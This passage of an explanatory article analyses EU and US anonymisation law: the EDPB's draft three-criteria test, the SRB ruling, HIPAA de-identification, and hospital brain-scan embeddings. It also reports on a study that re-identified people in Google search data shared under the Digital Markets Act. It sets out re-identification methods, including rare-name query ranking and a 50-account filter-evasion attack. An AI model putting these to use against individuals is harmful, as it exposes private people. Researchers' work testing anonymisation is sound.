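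The draft also warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motive, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. This weakens Santos and colleagues' argument that linkage requires deliberate intent.

### EDPS v SRB

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular Español. It sent comments from the bank's shareholders to the accounting firm Deloitte, with names replaced by codes, but its privacy statement did not mention Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, ruled against the SRB. In April 2023 a lower EU court annulled that decision because the comments were not personal data from Deloitte's perspective, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The Court of Justice ruled on the appeal on 4 September 2025.

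The Court accepted that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. But it rejected the SRB's argument that this excused its failure to tell people about Deloitte. An organisation must tell people about any recipients of their data when it collects the data, and at that point the SRB knew who had written each comment. Likewise, the hospital would have to tell patients that a research institute will receive their embeddings, even if the institute could never identify anyone.

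The EDPB draws two further limits from EU law. A company that processes the file on the hospital's instructions must judge it from the hospital's perspective, so it can't call the rows anonymous while the hospital can identify the people in them. If the institute is reasonably likely to pass the file to a clinic that may be able to name Ruth, the data are personal for the clinic and, indirectly, for the institute.

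In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to the GDPR that would remove the second limit. Information would not be personal data for a holder who has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if a later recipient has such means. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that this contradicts the Court's ruling. PPC Land reported in July 2026 that negotiations were continuing.

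### The three criteria

The EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* on 7 July 2026 and took comments from 8 July to 30 October. The guidelines update a 2014 opinion, and the final version may differ from the draft. Under the draft, data that meet three criteria count as anonymous.

"No record isolation" means the data contain no unique combination of values relating to one person. "No linkage" means nobody can connect a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to another record of the same person. "No inference" means nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the released data, not just on general knowledge or data about the wider population.

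The EDPB has a test for whether a conclusion about a person depends on that person's own data. Let *D* be the original data, *D*′ the same data without Ruth, and *A* the anonymisation process. If a prediction about Ruth works equally well from *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D*′), it comes from what the other patients have in common with her. Differential privacy limits how much these two outputs can differ.

Data that fails a criterion needs further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous. In an example PPC Land takes from the draft, a cinema asks thirty open questions, so nearly every set of answers is unique. The data can still be anonymous because nothing connects the answers to anybody.

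A re-identification technique needs to identify only one person to succeed, provided the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the result. In one of the EDPB's examples, somebody estimates the salaries of a large workforce but gets only one right and can't tell which, so the technique fails. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues matched X-rays to reports, about 99 of their 100 highest-confidence links were correct if the attacker knew the year, which would surely be enough. Without the year, about 68 were correct. The EDPB's draft doesn't settle whether that is enough, because it gives no figure for sufficient confidence.

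### The hospital's file, tested twice

A data holder can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it checks whether anyone could identify somebody, regardless of differences in what people know. Under the contextual approach, it checks what each likely recipient could do. The table shows the contextual approach for the clinic, which has named scans of some of the hospital's patients, and for an independent research institute, which has no scans and no contact with patients.

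| Criterion | Clinic with named scans | Institute without scans |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | Fails, because almost every row is unique | Fails for the same reason |
| No linkage | Fails, because its scans can be matched to the rows | Met, if it has no realistic way to get scans |
| No inference | Fails, because a match reveals Ruth's 2021 diagnosis | Probably met, because it can't tell whom a prediction concerns |
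| Likely result | Personal data | Anonymous for the institute, if the file stays there |

Bajar and colleagues tested brain embeddings for linkage and attribute inference with the last two criteria in mind. They concluded that replacing scans with embeddings is "insufficient on its own to establish anonymity". The table supports this conclusion, since the patients in the right-hand column are protected only because the institute has no scans.

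The clinic could learn some things from the file without breaching the third criterion. If it trained a dementia model on the hospital's rows and applied the model to its own scan of Ruth, the prediction would be almost the same even if her row were left out of the training data. Reading the diagnosis in her row would breach the criterion, because that information disappears if the hospital removes the row.

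The institute also has to consider leaks. In the EDPB's closest example, an institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. That institute assumes that hackers or an accidental recipient might one day obtain the table, but concludes that they are very unlikely to include anyone who knows which patients are in it. For embeddings, the equivalent danger is that the file reaches somebody with named scans. According to the expert consensus on neuroimaging, such scans are hard for outsiders to obtain, which supports the institute's case unless it works closely with other hospitals in the city.

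If the hospital offers the file as a public download, the clinic becomes one of the recipients. The hospital then has to assess the file from the clinic's perspective too, and the file is not anonymous to the clinic. The same 10,000 rows could therefore be anonymous on the institute's secure server but personal data on the hospital's website.

### The American list

The US health-privacy rule under HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify data. The first, safe harbour, is a checklist. According to Rijo, the hospital must remove eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses, full-face photographs, biometric identifiers and any other unique identifying code. It may keep years but not exact dates, must put everyone aged 90 or over in a single group, and may keep the first three digits of a postal code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover.

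The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. In Rijo's example, a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare disease fails this condition even after removing everything on the list.

The second way is to have a statistical expert determine and document that the risk of re-identification is very small. This costs more but lets the hospital keep more detail.

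Ruth's row contains an embedding, a diagnosis and a year, so safe harbour depends mainly on whether the embedding is a biometric identifier or a unique identifying code. A bank's face template exists to recognise a customer, while the hospital's embeddings exist to study disease, so a test based on purpose would put only the template on safe harbour's list of identifiers. A test based on capability could include the embeddings too, because AnatCL's embeddings matched most scans to another scan of the same person, as a biometric identifier does.

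A test based on capability fits the aim of the rule better but is difficult to apply. It would need a threshold because models differ in how many scans they can match, and SAM-Med3D matched far fewer of the same scans. It could also cover the scans themselves and tables of anatomical measurements, which identify people just as well. A test based on purpose avoids these problems but would let a hospital release embeddings that anyone with the right scans could link to individuals.

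The knowledge condition gives hospitals an incentive not to test their embeddings. If a hospital tests them on repeat scans and finds that they match, it would struggle to claim that it doesn't know they could identify someone, a claim it could make more easily without the test. The expert route suits embeddings better because the expert can measure how well they link and consider who has other scans.

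### Identifying people in anonymised search data

A dispute over web searches has tested the European idea of anonymity in practice. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with competing search engines after anonymising any personal data. These data are text, not embeddings, but the arguments apply to both. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the first proposal from Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, and competitors showed no meaningful interest in the resulting dataset. The Commission therefore set out its own measures on 16 July 2026.

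Google must remove user names and exact times, but not the day. It must delete the longest 5% of queries in each language and any query containing a name, an address or a single word that fewer than 50 signed-in users have searched for in 13 months. At least 1,000 signed-in users must share each remaining combination of language, region and device type. Recipients must also accept regular audits and sign contracts that forbid re-identification.

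Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) tested these measures in *Anonymous in Name Only*. Alphabet, which had wanted stricter filtering, paid the study's expenses and supplied six months of real data processed as the Commission required. The Irish data alone held about 4.9 billion records. (The paper's text gives this figure in millions, but its table lists 25.7 million records for a single day.) About 44% of the Irish records had a unique combination of query, language, region, device and day.

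In the Spanish data, the researchers searched for unique queries containing the equivalent of "my name is" or "my name", and found 421,314. They had a language model rank these queries by how rare the full names were and whether the query mentioned a place. Then they looked up the top 100 by hand and identified about a dozen people, including a woman who had written that she had suffered mistreatment. In a narrower search for people asking about the numerology of their names, they identified five people from the top 15 results. The experiments cost less than $50 in total.

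These names passed the filter because it can miss a full name and then check each word separately. A rare combination of a first name and two surnames passes if each word is common enough on its own. Irish postcodes, each of which belongs to a single address, passed for the same reason. The researchers grouped requests for directions that started from the same postcode, linked several searches to each of two households, and found the names of people who ran businesses there.

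Identifying a dozen people among 100 records does not give a rate for the whole dataset, because the researchers chose the 100 most promising of 421,314 records, which were themselves a tiny part of the data. The identifications are also less certain than the paper suggests. The researchers usually accepted a match when they found one person online with the right name in the right province, and they report no check against Google's account records. Someone else with the same name but no online presence could have typed the query. Barth-Jones raised the same objection to the identification of Governor Weld. Most of the matches are probably right, though, because the double surnames are rare and the provinces match.

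The paper also describes an attack that the researchers did not carry out. Somebody who wants to track a particular person could search for that person's address from 50 accounts, so that the address passes the filter. Google allows four accounts per phone number, so 13 numbers would be enough. Later searches containing the address would appear in the shared data, and would probably come from somebody who lives there.

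### Strict and risk-based anonymity

Sánchez and colleagues read the law strictly and think anonymisation must prevent anyone from identifying any person with certainty. They point out that even a 0.1% risk would affect hundreds of thousands of people in the countries concerned.

In September, the privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines, whom the Commission paid to help design the measures, had defended a risk-based reading in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, which he wrote as Ted. He accepts that altering the data leaves some risk, which contracts and audits then have to reduce. He considers the remaining risk too high if an attacker can do any of the following with high certainty: find a chosen person's searches with significant probability, name the person behind a random search with significant probability, or identify many people by fairly simple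 methods. He doesn't think the measures have failed if somebody can identify a few unusual records. A legal commentary, Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026), states a similar view in its title.

| Question | Strict reading | Risk-based reading |
|---|---|---|
| What must anonymisation prevent? | Certain identification of anyone | Likely identification, or simple identification of many people |
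| Do a dozen identified people show failure? | Yes | Not on their own |
| What can contracts and audits do? | Control how recipients use the data, but not make them anonymous | Make a small remaining risk insignificant |
| What is the preferred method? | A formal guarantee, such as k-anonymity for the whole record | Filters, tests against realistic attackers, and audits |

Desfontaines was responding to Google, which had earlier said that its team identified users in under two hours from data processed under a preliminary version of the measures. According to PPC Land, he replied that Google had ignored the contracts and used more resources than a real recipient would, but the Commission's team also enlarged the regions and raised the minimum group size. The objection about resources applies less to the exercise by Sánchez and colleagues, which used the final measures and methods that needed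 few resources. The exercise still doesn't show that an attacker could identify a large number of people, since the researchers examined only a few hundred records by hand. Working further down the ranked list would show how quickly the success rate falls. The European Commission can reopen its decision if independent tests change the facts behind it.

The EDPB's draft partly supports both sides. It requires the chance of identification to be insignificant, not zero, which is less than Sánchez and colleagues demand. Their finding that the search data fail all three criteria is not decisive, because a failure only calls for further analysis. The fact that they identified people is stronger evidence. Under the draft, contracts alone can't make data anonymous, and the risk must be insignificant for every person in the file, which fits poorly with the defence that identification does not happen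 on a large scale.

"Anonymised" also has a narrower meaning in the search case. The Commission's measures protect only the person who typed a query, so the data still contain personal information about the people searched for, and recipients remain bound by the GDPR. A hospital therefore can't cite the case as a precedent for treating a file as fully exempt from the GDPR.

The strict reading has its own difficulty with embeddings. In an earlier dispute with Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, de Montjoye and Pentland (2016) argued in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"* that k-anonymity methods fail on modern data with many features per person. Embeddings are this kind of data, so a hospital that followed the strict reading could release group averages but hardly a useful row for each patient. Under the risk-based reading, the hospital could give individual rows to an audited institute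 that holds no scans, but it still could not publish AnatCL's embeddings for anyone to download, because a clinic with named scans could find a chosen patient.
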